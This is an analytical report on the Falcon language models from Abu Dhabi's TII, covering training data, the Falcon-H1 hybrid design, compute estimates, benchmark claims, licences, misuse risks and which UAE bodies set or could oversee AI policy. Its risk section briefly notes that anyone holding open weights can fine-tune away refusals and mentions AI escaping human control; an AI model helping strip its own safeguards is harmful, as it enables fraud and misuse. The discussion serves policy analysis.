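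Web pages made up 84 per cent of the training text. Many developers then believed that a good model also needed a large share of books, technical papers and other hand-picked sources. TII tested this by training small models of identical design on different collections of text and comparing their scores on English-language tasks. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 57.4 per cent after training on lightly processed web text. Filtering out poor pages raised the score to 58.2, and removing duplicates as well raised it to 59.8. A model of the same design trained on the Pile, a popular hand-picked collection, scored 57.9.

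The gain over The Pile was unlikely to be due to chance. But C4, an older web collection, scored 59.6, so TII's text was not clearly better than the best existing web data. Its main advantage was volume. TII had collected 5 trillion tokens of filtered English text, enough to train Falcon-180B without repeating anything, and published 600 billion of them for other developers to use.

TII was cautious about the design of the model itself. It largely copied the architecture of Google's PaLM and checked each choice with small experiments. It left out state-space models because nobody had yet shown that they worked at large scale, though they became central to Falcon two years later.

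Almazrouei and colleagues ranked Falcon-180B among the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and PaLM-2 Large. They reported that it nearly matched PaLM-2 Large, which put it just short of the frontier by their own definition. The evidence for the ranking was also thin, since they compared Falcon with GPT-4 on only a limited set of tasks. The result was still remarkable for a laboratory that had begun writing its training software about a year earlier.

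### Smaller models with longer training

Falcon-180B typically needed a server with eight high-end chips just to answer questions, which put it out of reach for most users. TII's next general-purpose models were far smaller. Falcon 2 had 11 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon 3 model had 10 billion.

Falcon 3 also relied less on training from scratch. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), which covers models from many developers, lists 5 trillion training tokens for the 11-billion-parameter model, 2 trillion for the largest Falcon 3 model and 100 billion for a Falcon 3 model with 3 billion parameters. The Falcon 3 figures very probably count extra training on weights taken from another Falcon model. Reusing weights saves much computing because the new model starts with most of what the old one learned.

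TII returned to training from scratch with Falcon-H1 in 2025. *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025) describes six models, from about 0.5 billion to 34 billion parameters. TII had trained Falcon-180B on about 19 tokens of text per parameter, close to the ratio researchers then thought made the best use of a fixed amount of computing. It trained the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 model on about 540 tokens per parameter and the smallest on about 4,800.

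Training a small model for so long is wasteful if the developer only wants the best model for its training budget, but it makes more sense if many people will run the model, because each answer costs less. A small model also suits AI71's customers, who may want to run it on their own computers.

### How the Falcon-H1 hybrid works

Most language models use a design called the Transformer, which depends on attention. To predict the next token, attention compares the current token with every earlier one and draws on those that seem relevant. This is precise but takes a lot of computation. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

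Mamba, a type of state-space model, processes text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, which it updates at each token. A text twice as long therefore takes only about twice the work. But the summary can lose details, such as a figure that appeared once many pages earlier.

Falcon-H1 uses attention and Mamba side by side in every layer. Both receive the same input, and the layer combines their results. To decide how much of each to use, Zuo and colleagues divided a layer's capacity into eight parts and tried all 21 ways of sharing them among attention, Mamba and the layer's other main component. They tested these mixtures on models with about 1.2 billion parameters. The models performed best when attention got one part in eight, the smallest share they allowed.

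The team also had to fix sharp, repeated jumps in the model's error during early training experiments. The researchers traced the jumps to a quantity in Mamba that controls both how strongly a new token enters the summary and how quickly older information fades. When the model needed both recent and distant information, training pushed this quantity in opposite directions and overshot. Capping the quantity removed the jumps completely, and the team found that scaling it down by a constant factor was a gentler solution. This is original work on training large models, and good evidence that TII does more than follow other laboratories' methods.

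In TII's tests, the hybrid Falcon-H1-34B was much faster than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on long texts but slightly slower on short ones. At the longest lengths tested, about 262,000 tokens, it processed input up to four times as fast and generated output up to eight times as fast.

Falcon was fast but not always accurate on long inputs. With inputs of 131,000 tokens, it scored 62 on answering questions from retrieved documents, ahead of three competitors. But it scored only 57 on recalling specific facts from the text, against 86 for Qwen3-32B and 82 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Zuo and colleagues blamed the training data rather than the architecture. They may be right, but one would also expect a model that relies mostly on a fixed-size summary to lose details. A lawyer searching a long contract for one clause might prefer a slower model with better recall.

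### From web pages to rewritten text

TII also changed its approach to training data. Web pages fell from 40 per cent of the mixture at the start of Falcon-H1-34B's training to less than 15 per cent by the end, while rewritten text grew from almost nothing to 52 per cent. TII had other language models produce this text by rephrasing web pages, books, code and mathematics to reduce noise and fit more knowledge into each sentence. Such text made up about three-quarters of the smallest Falcon-H1 model's data.

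The team also trained on its best data several times, whereas Falcon-180B was trained on each text once. Zuo and colleagues estimated how long a model retains particular examples and concluded that repeating good data did less harm than many researchers feared.

These findings conflict less with the 2023 experiments than they seem to. The earlier tests covered English-language tasks, and Almazrouei and colleagues had warned that training on web text would probably prepare a model poorly for programming. By 2025 developers competed largely on mathematics, science and code.

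Rewriting the training text makes Falcon's origins harder to trace. TII used both its own models and other developers' open models for the rewriting, so some of Falcon's knowledge and behavior may come from systems TII did not build. An outside examiner tracing the source of a bias or dangerous knowledge would need to know which models produced the text.

### How much computing TII has used

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, measured in FLOP. A simple formula gives a good estimate:

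training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

For Falcon-180B, 6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Almazrouei and colleagues reported almost exactly the same total in a different unit. For Falcon-H1-34B, which has 33.6 billion parameters and processed about 18 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute used in TII's largest documented training run therefore fell only slightly in two years, although the newer model is less than a fifth the size.

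The table applies the formula to four Falcon models and two competitors. The Qwen3 token count is the one Zuo and colleagues cite, and the Llama figures are Meta's own.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B (2023) | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Falcon-180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon-H1-7B (2025) | 7.6 billion | 12 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
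| Falcon-H1-34B (2025) | 33.6 billion | 18 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the numbers needed for this calculation, so outsiders have to estimate their totals indirectly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that the largest runs of 2025 took more than 10²⁶. By those estimates, Falcon-180B used roughly a fifth as much compute as GPT-4, the leading model of its time, while Falcon-H1-34B used less than 4 per cent as much as the largest 2025 runs. The estimates are rough, but even if they are off by a factor of two or three, TII has fallen much further behind in scale.

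TII seems to have chosen this, at least in part. It trained the six Falcon-H1 models together on 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed, a plausible rate for training, the whole family would have taken about a month to train. At that rate, the same chips could in about ten weeks pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. TII could probably have trained a much larger model in 2025, though not with as much compute as the largest American runs used.

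### Test results for Falcon-H1

Zuo and colleagues claim that Falcon-H1-34B rivals or beats models about twice its size. The table shows some of their scores, in per cent, for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Test | Falcon-H1-34B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 84.1 | 80.9 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 49.7 | 49.5 | 45.0 | 42.1 | 51.2 |
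| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 16.7 | 19.8 | 15.2 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 49.7 | 45.0 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 40.1 |
| Mixed tasks (LiveBench) | 46.3 | 63.1 | 54.0 | 53.1 | 54.2 |

The claim is fair for knowledge and science. The statement that Falcon led "across the entire Science category" is slightly overstated, because Llama 4 Scout scored higher on GPQA Diamond. On LiveBench, Falcon scored below all six competitors in the full comparison.

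TII tested Qwen3 with its "thinking mode" turned off, which made it look weaker than it was. In that mode, Qwen3 works through a problem at length before answering. TII turned it off so that all the models would answer in the same way, which is reasonable for comparing quick answers. But anyone choosing between the two models could have used Qwen3's thinking mode, and Falcon-H1 had no equivalent until the following year.

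All these competitors have open weights, and TII left the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google out of its main comparison. In 2023 it had compared Falcon with GPT-4. The change suggests that TII no longer sees Falcon as a competitor at the frontier.

Outside researchers have mostly used Falcon-H1 to study how hybrid models work. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tests the smallest version under 84 conditions, including removing the attention or Mamba part from each layer in turn. It uses models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, partly because one chip could run every test on them. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) uses two Falcon-H1 models to study faster text generation, switching off attention to produce a quick first draft. Open weights make such studies possible, but neither was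 designed to check TII's comparisons with larger models, and the evidence for those comparisons still comes mainly from TII.

### Falcon-H1R and the value of extra training

In January 2026 TII released Falcon-H1R 7B, a reasoning model that writes out long solutions before answering. Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues built it in two stages from the existing 7-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 model (*Falcon-H1R*, 2026).

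They first trained it on 3.1 million examples, many of them long worked solutions in mathematics, science and programming that another model had written. They mostly kept solutions with correct answers and gave more weight to hard problems. Solutions from a single teacher model worked better than a mixture from several, perhaps because mixing styles of reasoning made it harder for the model to learn. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tried problems itself and training strengthened the approaches that did better. Most of the improvement came from the first stage.

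The ordinary Falcon-H1-7B scored 14 per cent on AIME 2025, a contest for strong American school students, while Falcon-H1R scored 83 per cent. The two tests used different settings, but that cannot explain a gap this large. The gap shows how much turning off Qwen3's thinking mode could have mattered in the earlier comparison.

The first stage would have used less than 4 per cent of the compute that went into the original 7-billion-parameter model, even if every example had been the maximum 48,000 tokens long. The true figure is probably much lower. These estimates exclude the reinforcement learning and the work of writing the solutions.

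Chaabane and colleagues compared Falcon-H1R with larger open reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B, Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They report that it consistently matched or beat models two to seven times its size. TII also named Nvidia's 47-billion-parameter Nemotron H as a rival in its announcement, according to Scientific Computing World's *TII launches Falcon Reasoning*. The researchers also tried a method that generates up to 512 attempts at each problem, drops the low-confidence ones and combines the rest. This raised the AIME 2025 score to 96.7 per cent.

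These scores are impressive for a model that can run on a single good graphics card. But the test problems have short answers that a computer can check, so the scores are much weaker evidence that Falcon could plan a research project or maintain a large program, the kind of work on which the leading developers now compete.

### Arabic, images and speech

Falcon comes closest to leading its field in Arabic. TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) presents models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. TII trained them on about 300 billion tokens of Arabic, English and other text, less than 2 per cent of the amount used for the largest Falcon-H1 model, so it almost certainly started from Falcon-H1's weights.

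TII measured the largest model at about 75 per cent on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a collection of Arabic tests, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.7 per cent and beat competitors including Qwen3-8B and two Arabic models, Fanar-9B and ALLaM-7B. TII named only open models as competitors, so the results do not show that Falcon was better at Arabic than the best closed models.

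Increasing the model's size helped little with dialects. The 7-billion-parameter model scored in the mid-50s on a test of Arabic dialects and culture, while the 34-billion-parameter model scored about 53. Better examples of everyday speech probably matter more than extra parameters.

TII's most recent language model, Falcon-Emirati, fits that pattern. TII released the 7-billion-parameter model for the UAE's dialect and culture in October 2026, Aletihad reported. According to Al Bayan, TII announced it with two other models. *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) presented a speech-recognition model at the same time.

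TII has also built models for images. Falcon Perception, from May 2026, combines vision and language with only 600 million parameters. TII (2026) says it matches leading systems such as Meta's SAM3, which picks out objects in pictures, and suggests using it in factories, robots and document processing. It may be a leading model for certain visual tasks, but it is too specialised to count as a frontier model.

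Other institutions in Abu Dhabi also build models. In September 2026 MBZUAI, the emirate's AI university, released K2 Horizon, a family of six models that Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, describes as the largest "fully open" models in the world. A "fully open" release normally includes the training data and code, which is more than TII offers with Falcon-H1. A month later MBZUAI and the company Inception42 released Jais 3, a new Arabic model that covers many dialects, according to Arafa (2026), in *Talking your language*. TII's January claim to have the best Arabic model may therefore already be out of date.

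### What the licences allow

TII released Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software for any purpose if they keep certain notices.

TII released Falcon-180B under its own "Responsible use license", which added an acceptable use policy and required companies to get TII's permission before selling access to the model as an online service. The permission requirement protected TII's commercial interests more than the public, since a cloud provider could otherwise have earned money from the model without paying TII.

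Falcon-H1 also has a licence written by TII, which allows commercial use but again includes an acceptable-use policy. Zuo and colleagues call it a permissive open-source licence, but the usual definition of open source doesn't allow a licence to forbid particular uses, so "open weights" is more accurate.

These policies give TII grounds to act against a company that openly breaks them, but they are a weak defence against anyone else. A criminal can download the weights, run them on a private computer and ignore the terms, and TII would probably never find out.

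### Which risks models of this size raise

The Falcon models released so far are unlikely to add much to the most severe AI risks that governments and developers worry about, such as expert help with biological weapons, largely automated cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. Someone looking for dangerous help could download a stronger open model from another developer, and nothing in TII's published results suggests that Falcon has unusual abilities in these areas. This assessment is based on Falcon's general capability, and testing directly for dangerous abilities would give better evidence.

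Falcon can cause more ordinary kinds of harm. A 7-billion-parameter model can write convincing scam messages, false news stories or simple malicious code cheaply and in large quantities. Anyone with the weights can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The risk may be greatest in Arabic dialects, where Falcon has fewer good competitors. A fraudster posing as an Emirati bank clerk, for example, might find Falcon-Emirati more useful than a much larger general model.

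Mistakes in normal use are another risk, which depends more on the task than on the size of the model. TII warns that Falcon-H1-Arabic can invent facts and that nobody should rely on it alone for medical, legal or financial decisions. But in the same announcement, TII recommends the 34-billion-parameter version for "high-stakes tasks", including legal analysis and medical summaries. Both statements can hold if a professional checks every result, but busy people often fail to do so. The risk is greater when software such as TACTICA AI's uses a model to recommend a response in a military operation or an emergency.

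Falcon models could pose more severe risks if TII trained a much larger one, and in 2025 it had access to enough chips to begin. TII could also make a small model far more capable without a large training run, as it did with Falcon-H1R. Applying the same method to biology or computer security, with a strong teacher model, might give a specialized model dangerous skills with far less compute than any legal threshold. Outsiders could try this too, because they already have the weights. A rule based only on training compute would not cover such a model, so TII would need to test what each new model can do before release, including after further training by someone who wants to misuse it.

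## What it means to speak for the government on AI policy

Speaking for the government on AI policy can mean proposing a policy, deciding it, representing the state abroad or convening others to discuss it. Several officials could plausibly claim to answer for the government on a policy question such as whether TII must test its models before release.

If an official drafts and submits a rule that developers must test models for dangerous abilities before release, the official is proposing policy. The rule has no force until someone with legal authority adopts it. A representative can then promise other governments that the UAE will apply it. Convening requires money, a venue and willing guests, but no legal authority. People can easily mistake it for the other roles, because a state body that hosts a summit on AI rules can look as if it is in charge of them.

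| Body | Proposing | Deciding | Representing the UAE abroad | Convening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATRC | Yes, under its founding law | Research priorities and grants | In general science, not AI policy | Yes, often |
| AIATC | Yes | Yes, on AI strategy and investment in Abu Dhabi | No known mandate | Not its main work |
| Executive Council | Mostly receives proposals | Yes, on Abu Dhabi's policies and draft laws | No | Not its main work |
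| Federal minister for AI | Yes, nationally | As one member of the Cabinet | Yes | Yes |

ATRC has a legal right to propose policy, and in practice it also convenes others. It shares in decisions through its leaders, since its chairman and Secretary-General both sit on AIATC and the chairman also leads the Executive Council.

The Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC) has no general authority to represent the UAE. The constitution gives foreign affairs to the federation, so an emirate body can normally speak for the whole state only if the federal government asks it to. The federal government asked ATRC to represent the country in the International Science Council, which deals with science in general.

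### AIATC and the Executive Council

Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, acting as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, created AIATC by law in January 2024. Its job is to develop and implement policies and strategies for research, infrastructure and investment in AI and advanced technology, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* dates the law to 22 January and adds that AIATC draws up funding and research plans, chooses investment priorities and can start its own initiatives.

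Much of this overlaps with ATRC's work, since both bodies can set priorities for AI research. If the two disagreed, AIATC would probably prevail. Its law is newer and more specific, which usually matters when two laws conflict, and its members include some of the emirate's most senior people.

AIATC began with six members. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed was chairman and Sheikh Khaled, who chairs ATRC's board, was vice-chairman. The others were Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Jassem Al Zaabi, Faisal Al Bannai of ATRC and Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42.

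Sheikh Mohamed later enlarged AIATC to nine members, adding Ahmed Al Mazrouei, Sultan Al Jaber and Mohamed Al Suwaidi, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. In 2025 he enlarged it to eleven, adding Humaid Abushibs and Ahmed Al Kuttab, the head of the Department of Government Enablement. The Media Office's notice of the 2025 change listed Al Mubarak as AIATC's Secretary General.

Al Bannai and Peng lead organisations that have built competing language models, Falcon and Jais. Both would have a say in rules that applied to their own products. Their expertise is useful because a council with nobody from a model developer would struggle to judge what a safety test costs or can detect. But the published notices of their appointments don't include a rule on when a member must stay out of a decision.

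AIATC also shares much of its leadership with ATRC. Sheikh Khaled, Al Bannai, Al Jaber, Al Mubarak and Al Suwaidi all sat on ATRC's board in April 2024, and Al Kuttab has attended its meetings. Together they make up more than half of AIATC. AIATC can overrule ATRC, but several of its members would then be overruling an organisation they helped to direct.

All eleven members attended AIATC's meeting on 6 October 2026. They discussed AI research, recruiting specialists, support for open-source models, the plan for Abu Dhabi's government to rely fully on AI by 2027, and the UAE–US AI campus, a very large data-centre site in Abu Dhabi. Al Bayan reported no decision on any of these subjects. At least two of the subjects concerned members' own organisations, because TII publishes open models and G42 is developing the campus.

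Al Bayan's report describes AIATC as Abu Dhabi's supreme authority for AI projects, investment and research. This description is stronger than the one in the 2024 notice, and it supports the view that AIATC, not ATRC, now decides the emirate's AI strategy. But the functions the report lists concern investment, research and development, and do not include testing models or inspecting the companies that make them.

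The Executive Council decides on ATRC's proposals, but most of its work has nothing to do with AI policy. In September 2026, at its first meeting to use an agentic AI platform, it approved both a larger programme to make the emirate more liveable and a nursery project, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). The council's secretary-general, Saif Ghobash, attended AIATC's October meeting, so the two bodies are at least in regular contact.

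### The federal minister for AI

Omar Al Olama has the clearest claim to speak for the whole UAE on AI. The country created a ministerial post for AI in 2017 and later widened its remit, and he is now minister of state for AI, digital economy and remote work applications, according to Monocle's *Partnership*.

He often gives the government's view to foreign audiences. In December 2023 he discussed AI regulation with Fortune (2023) and argued that governments must use the technology responsibly for the sake of current and future generations. Earlier that year he described Falcon as one result of two decades of planning, according to Axios' *UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers* (2023). In that interview a federal minister presented an emirate laboratory's model as part of a national plan, which helps explain why people abroad may assume TII's views are the UAE's.

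Al Olama doesn't decide national policy alone. The Ministerial Council for AI and Development, led by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a Vice President of the UAE, reviews federal policies and proposed laws. Al Bayan reported that in October 2026 the council discussed FedAI, a system that gives federal ministries AI assistants, and draft policies on subjects such as public health and cybersecurity. A federal rule on testing models would probably start at the new federal authority for AI and data and then go to the Cabinet, where Al Olama could argue for or against it.

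ATRC has no automatic role in this process. Federal officials can ask for its advice, and have good reason to, because it employs people who have trained large models, but they can also ask G42 or MBZUAI.

### Faisal Al Bannai's posts

ATRC's influence at the federal level comes largely through Al Bannai. On 5 April 2024 Sheikh Mohamed, as President of the UAE, appointed him adviser for strategic research and advanced technology affairs, with the rank of minister. Al Bannai kept his other posts.

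| Post | Type of organisation | Held since | Latest dated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General of ATRC | Abu Dhabi government body | May 2020 | Al Bayan, October 2026 |
| Chairman of EDGE | State-owned defence group | January 2022 | EDGE Group's biography, July 2025 |
| Member of AIATC | Abu Dhabi government body | January 2024 | Al Bayan, October 2026 |
| Chairman of AI71 | Company under VentureOne | February 2024 or earlier | F4 Fund's profile, mid-2026 |
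| Adviser to the President | Federal post | April 2024 | Al Bayan, November 2026 |

From April 2024 until at least July 2025, he held all five at once. Some of the overlap was public by 2023, when TII released Falcon 40B and a Reuters report in The Express Tribune identified him as both ATRC's Secretary-General and EDGE's chairman.

The combination may help the government act quickly. If the armed forces need a tool for reading satellite images, Al Bannai can put the request to TII's researchers, discuss production with EDGE and explain the result to the President. The combination also makes his public remarks hard to interpret, because a policy he recommends to the government may bring work or money to organisations he leads.

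Al Bannai's post as an adviser has brought him closer to deciding policy, which advisers do not normally do. In August 2026 the President created a National Programme for Advanced Science and Technologies, which links education and research to strategic industries. Al Bannai joined its Higher Committee, which approves the programme's policies, priorities and budget. Sheikh Mansour chairs the committee, and most of the other members are federal ministers.

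In its list of committee members, Al Bayan identified Al Bannai only as a presidential adviser and did not mention ATRC. His seat seems to depend on his relationship with the President rather than on ATRC's legal powers, so a new Secretary-General of ATRC would not necessarily inherit it. The programme concerns science and industry in general, so his seat does not put him in charge of national AI rules.

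Al Bannai sometimes comes close to representing the country. During Sheikh Mohamed's state visit to Germany in September 2026, Al Bannai called for the two countries to develop technology together and spoke of "our" partnership with Germany. Al Bayan gave both his federal and his ATRC titles. Relations between two states fit his work for the President much better than his job at an emirate research council. But he described his hopes for the partnership and did not announce an agreement.

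### Open models

Al Bannai spoke as a developer in his early statements about Falcon. In May 2023 he called the open-source release of Falcon 40B a milestone in "our commitment to fostering AI innovation", according to The National (2023). He told Reuters that ATRC wanted to contribute to the community and speed up the use of AI. He had no federal post at the time, and AIATC did not exist.

According to TIME, which included him in its 2024 list of influential people in AI, he decided to give the models away because he expected this to strengthen the UAE's credibility and attract talent, which are government aims that go beyond the product. He appears to have made the decision as head of the organisation that built the models, with no separate body responsible for AI policy.

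That decision probably did more to shape the UAE's position on open models than any draft ATRC has sent to the Executive Council. By the time AIATC first met, TII had already published models that anyone could copy, and foreign journalists had praised the country for it. AIATC could have changed course only by disowning one of Abu Dhabi's best-known AI achievements. More than three years after the first release, support for open-source models was on AIATC's agenda.

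Falcon has also had a role in the UAE's foreign relations. TIME reported that Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo had made deals with the UAE to use its models. Foreign governments can download open weights without a deal, so the agreements presumably also covered technical help or closer ties. ATRC was supplying a product for the UAE's diplomacy, which is different from deciding what its diplomats say about AI rules.

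At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, Al Bannai announced the Falcon Foundation and $300 million for open-source AI, according to Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?*. He spoke as the head of a developer that could offer funding. Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* describes the foundation as a non-profit that brings developers and policymakers together, and refers to its "regulatory and legal frameworks". As a non-profit, the foundation can set conditions for its own projects but cannot make rules for other developers.

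TII held its first open-source AI summit in Abu Dhabi that November. Al Bannai, by then also the President's adviser, argued there that a company controls a closed model and the data its customers provide, while anyone can build on an open one. According to The Brand Berries, he said countries, companies and individuals "need to decide who controls" AI. *In Abu Dhabi, proponents of open-source AI development make their case* (Combs, 2024) reports a similar argument from Hakim Hacid, chief researcher of TII's centre for AI and digital science, who told Combs that AI should not belong to "a handful of people".

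Both men spoke as developers, because they were promoting TII's approach at TII's own event, although Al Bannai's federal title gave his remarks more weight. Their argument is right about how the model is used, because customers can keep their data on their own computers. It is less convincing about control over how the model is made, because TII's staff still choose the training data and decide when to publish the weights.

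Al Bannai told TIME that "the real jewel is in the private data" and that the UAE had an advantage because it was willing to use such data, including hospital records, to train future proprietary models for government and business customers. He has not argued that every model should be open.

Al Bannai's roles are particularly hard to separate here. A developer can judge whether hospital records would improve a model, but the government decides whether patients must consent and whether a company may profit from the result. Al Bannai described the country's willingness to use the data while he was chairman of AI71, which sells AI to hospitals. The interview is better evidence of what he wanted than of any rule the government had adopted.

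### Regulation and sovereignty

In February 2024 Al Bannai and Al Olama took part in a round table on a possible global framework for regulating AI. *Towards a Responsible Future of AI* (2025), a record of the discussion from the UAE's federal AI office, lists Al Olama as a minister but Al Bannai as Secretary-General of ATRC and chairman of the company AI71. The World Governments Summit's *H.E. Faisal Albannai* gives Al Bannai the same two titles for his sessions on AI that year.

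By May 2025 Al Bannai also had a federal title. At the Governance of Emerging Technologies Summit in Abu Dhabi, he described AI as a "challenging dilemma" for governments that want both ethical safeguards and an edge in innovation, and added that many of them were "unable to put the brakes on" its development. Cabral (2025) called him a senior UAE official, which was fair because he was advising governments on how to approach the technology.

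ATRC had organised the summit with the UAE Public Prosecution, and more than 500 people attended, Aletihad reported. The partnership connected ATRC with a federal institution that enforces the law, but gave ATRC no power to make or enforce law. Hacid, a developer whose own work might be slowed by regulation, told Aletihad that experts from several disciplines should help lay the foundations for governing new technologies "without stifling development".

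Their concern about innovation is reasonable. A badly written rule could do little for safety while putting a small university model through the same expensive tests as a frontier model. But a call for balance is compatible with strict rules, light rules or none. A company would learn very little from these remarks about what it would have to do before releasing a model in Abu Dhabi.

Al Bannai has been more specific about sovereignty, by which he means the ability to build and maintain important technology at home. At the federal government's annual meetings in November 2026, he argued that the UAE should rely less on imported systems and give Emirati engineers more design work. His examples were drone parts and an AI system that analyses satellite images. He also praised the armed forces for working directly with industry and reporting problems from the field.

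Al Bannai was speaking as an official, and Al Bayan gave only his federal title. The case for local technology is strong when a foreign supplier could refuse to repair a drone during a war. Buying local would also bring business to EDGE and TII. Al Bayan did not name the maker of the image-analysis system, although TACTICA AI sells software of that kind. A rule requiring ministries to prefer local products would need more independent advice than a man with Al Bannai's posts can give.

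TII's leaders connect sovereignty with Falcon. Ray O. Johnson, a former chief executive of the institute, told Computer Weekly that Abu Dhabi had aimed from the start for AI that was "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". He was describing the emirate's policy, but he ran a laboratory and had no evident authority to set it.

In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power*, Hacid argues that open models let governments and companies run AI securely without giving up control of their data or infrastructure. He also believes that transparency often makes AI safer, because more people can test a model and suggest improvements. Outside testers can find faults that the developer missed, but by then people may already have copied the faulty weights.

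Hacid speaks as a researcher in that article, even when he praises the UAE's "whole-of-government approach". The article lists the federal minister, a national AI council, AIATC, and the country's AI strategies and charter as parts of this approach. It rightly leaves ATRC off the list and describes TII as the maker of Falcon.

### The Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies

TII and the World Economic Forum announced the Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies in January 2026, at the Forum's annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. The centre belongs to a network of Forum centres in countries including the United States, Germany, Japan and India. Its mandate is to carry out advanced research, encourage international cooperation and "advance global policy on emerging technologies", according to the Dubai Media Office.

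The centre concentrates on quantum computing, robotics, propulsion and space systems, and related uses of AI. It could therefore be a better place to discuss rules for delivery drones than rules for general-purpose language models such as Falcon. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said the centre would combine research, "policy leadership" and global collaboration.

TII and the Forum planned small trials of new technology, international meetings and regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a regulator lets companies test a product under temporary or relaxed rules and monitors the results. TII could design such a trial for delivery drones and supply the engineers, but an aviation regulator would have to permit the flights.

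Mohammad Al Gergawi, the federal minister of cabinet affairs, attended the signing. His presence suggests that the federal government supported the project, but the agreement was between a laboratory and a non-governmental organisation and did not commit the state. The federal government has its own partnership with the Forum.

The centre seems to have produced little since then, with no clear public sign of a completed trial, a working sandbox or a policy paper by early December 2026. Eleven months is a short time for a new centre, and some preparatory work may be private. So far, the centre is evidence that TII can bring an international partner to Abu Dhabi, but not that it has changed policy anywhere.

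### How far ATRC speaks for the government

It is accurate to say that ATRC speaks for the government on Abu Dhabi's research policy, where it has legal powers. The description is partly accurate for open models, because ATRC acted first and the government has since supported the same approach. It is misleading for AI regulation, because ATRC can't adopt rules and federal bodies handle national policy.

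Al Bannai has a better claim to speak for the government than the organisation he runs does. Listeners can reasonably assume he knows what the President wants when he discusses the defence industry as the President's adviser. But his remarks recommending open models at a TII event are better understood as a developer's case for its own product, unless AIATC or the Cabinet has adopted the same position.

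A foreign government that wanted the UAE to require safety tests for all advanced models would have to ask the federal government. If it only wanted TII to test Falcon, ATRC could agree without changing any law. TII made that kind of promise in 2024, when it signed safety commitments as a developer, alongside private companies, at an AI summit in Seoul.

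## Who could independently oversee the council's models

A safety promise is easier to trust when somebody outside the laboratory can check it. Independent oversight of Falcon would mean scrutiny by a body that ATRC and TII do not control or fund, and that can obtain information and require changes. Such a body has to pass five tests:

- Separate appointment: nobody who runs ATRC or TII chooses or dismisses its leaders.
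- Separate funding: its budget does not depend on ATRC.
- A right to information: it can obtain internal test results and unreleased models, even if TII objects.
- Technical skill: its staff, or experts it hires, can test a language model.
- Power to require changes: it can make TII fix a fault or delay a release.

An engineer at TII might suspect, a week before release, that a new Falcon model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in hospital software. ATRC's board exercises management control, so it would want to know how a delay would affect its plans. A financial auditor could check what the training run cost. TII's own testers could investigate, perhaps very well, but they would report to managers who want the release to go ahead. A newspaper could criticise the model after release if its reporters learned of the problem. These checks are useful, but none gives an outsider the right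 to test the model and delay its release.

The first test is hard to apply in Abu Dhabi, where the Ruler appoints the heads of many public bodies and his son chairs ATRC. A strict reading would exclude almost every public body in the emirate, so the table uses a looser one: a body passes if ATRC's leaders have no part in choosing who runs it. The table includes two foreign authorities, the EU AI Office, which enforces European rules on general-purpose models, and the US Department of Commerce, which controls exports of American chips.

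| Body | Separate appointment | Separate funding | Right to information | Technical skill | Power to require changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | No | Yes | Yes | No known testing staff | Yes |
| AIATC | No | Unclear | Unclear | Some | Probably |
| Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | In auditing | Partly |
| Federal data regulator | Yes | Yes | Unclear for TII | In data protection | Unclear for TII |
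| Federal cybersecurity body | Yes | Yes | Unclear | In security | Unclear |
| Abu Dhabi universities | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| UAE press | Mostly | Mostly | No | Rarely | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Limited | Yes, but a small team | Only in Europe |
| US Department of Commerce | Yes | Yes | About chips | Yes, but not used for this | Over chips |
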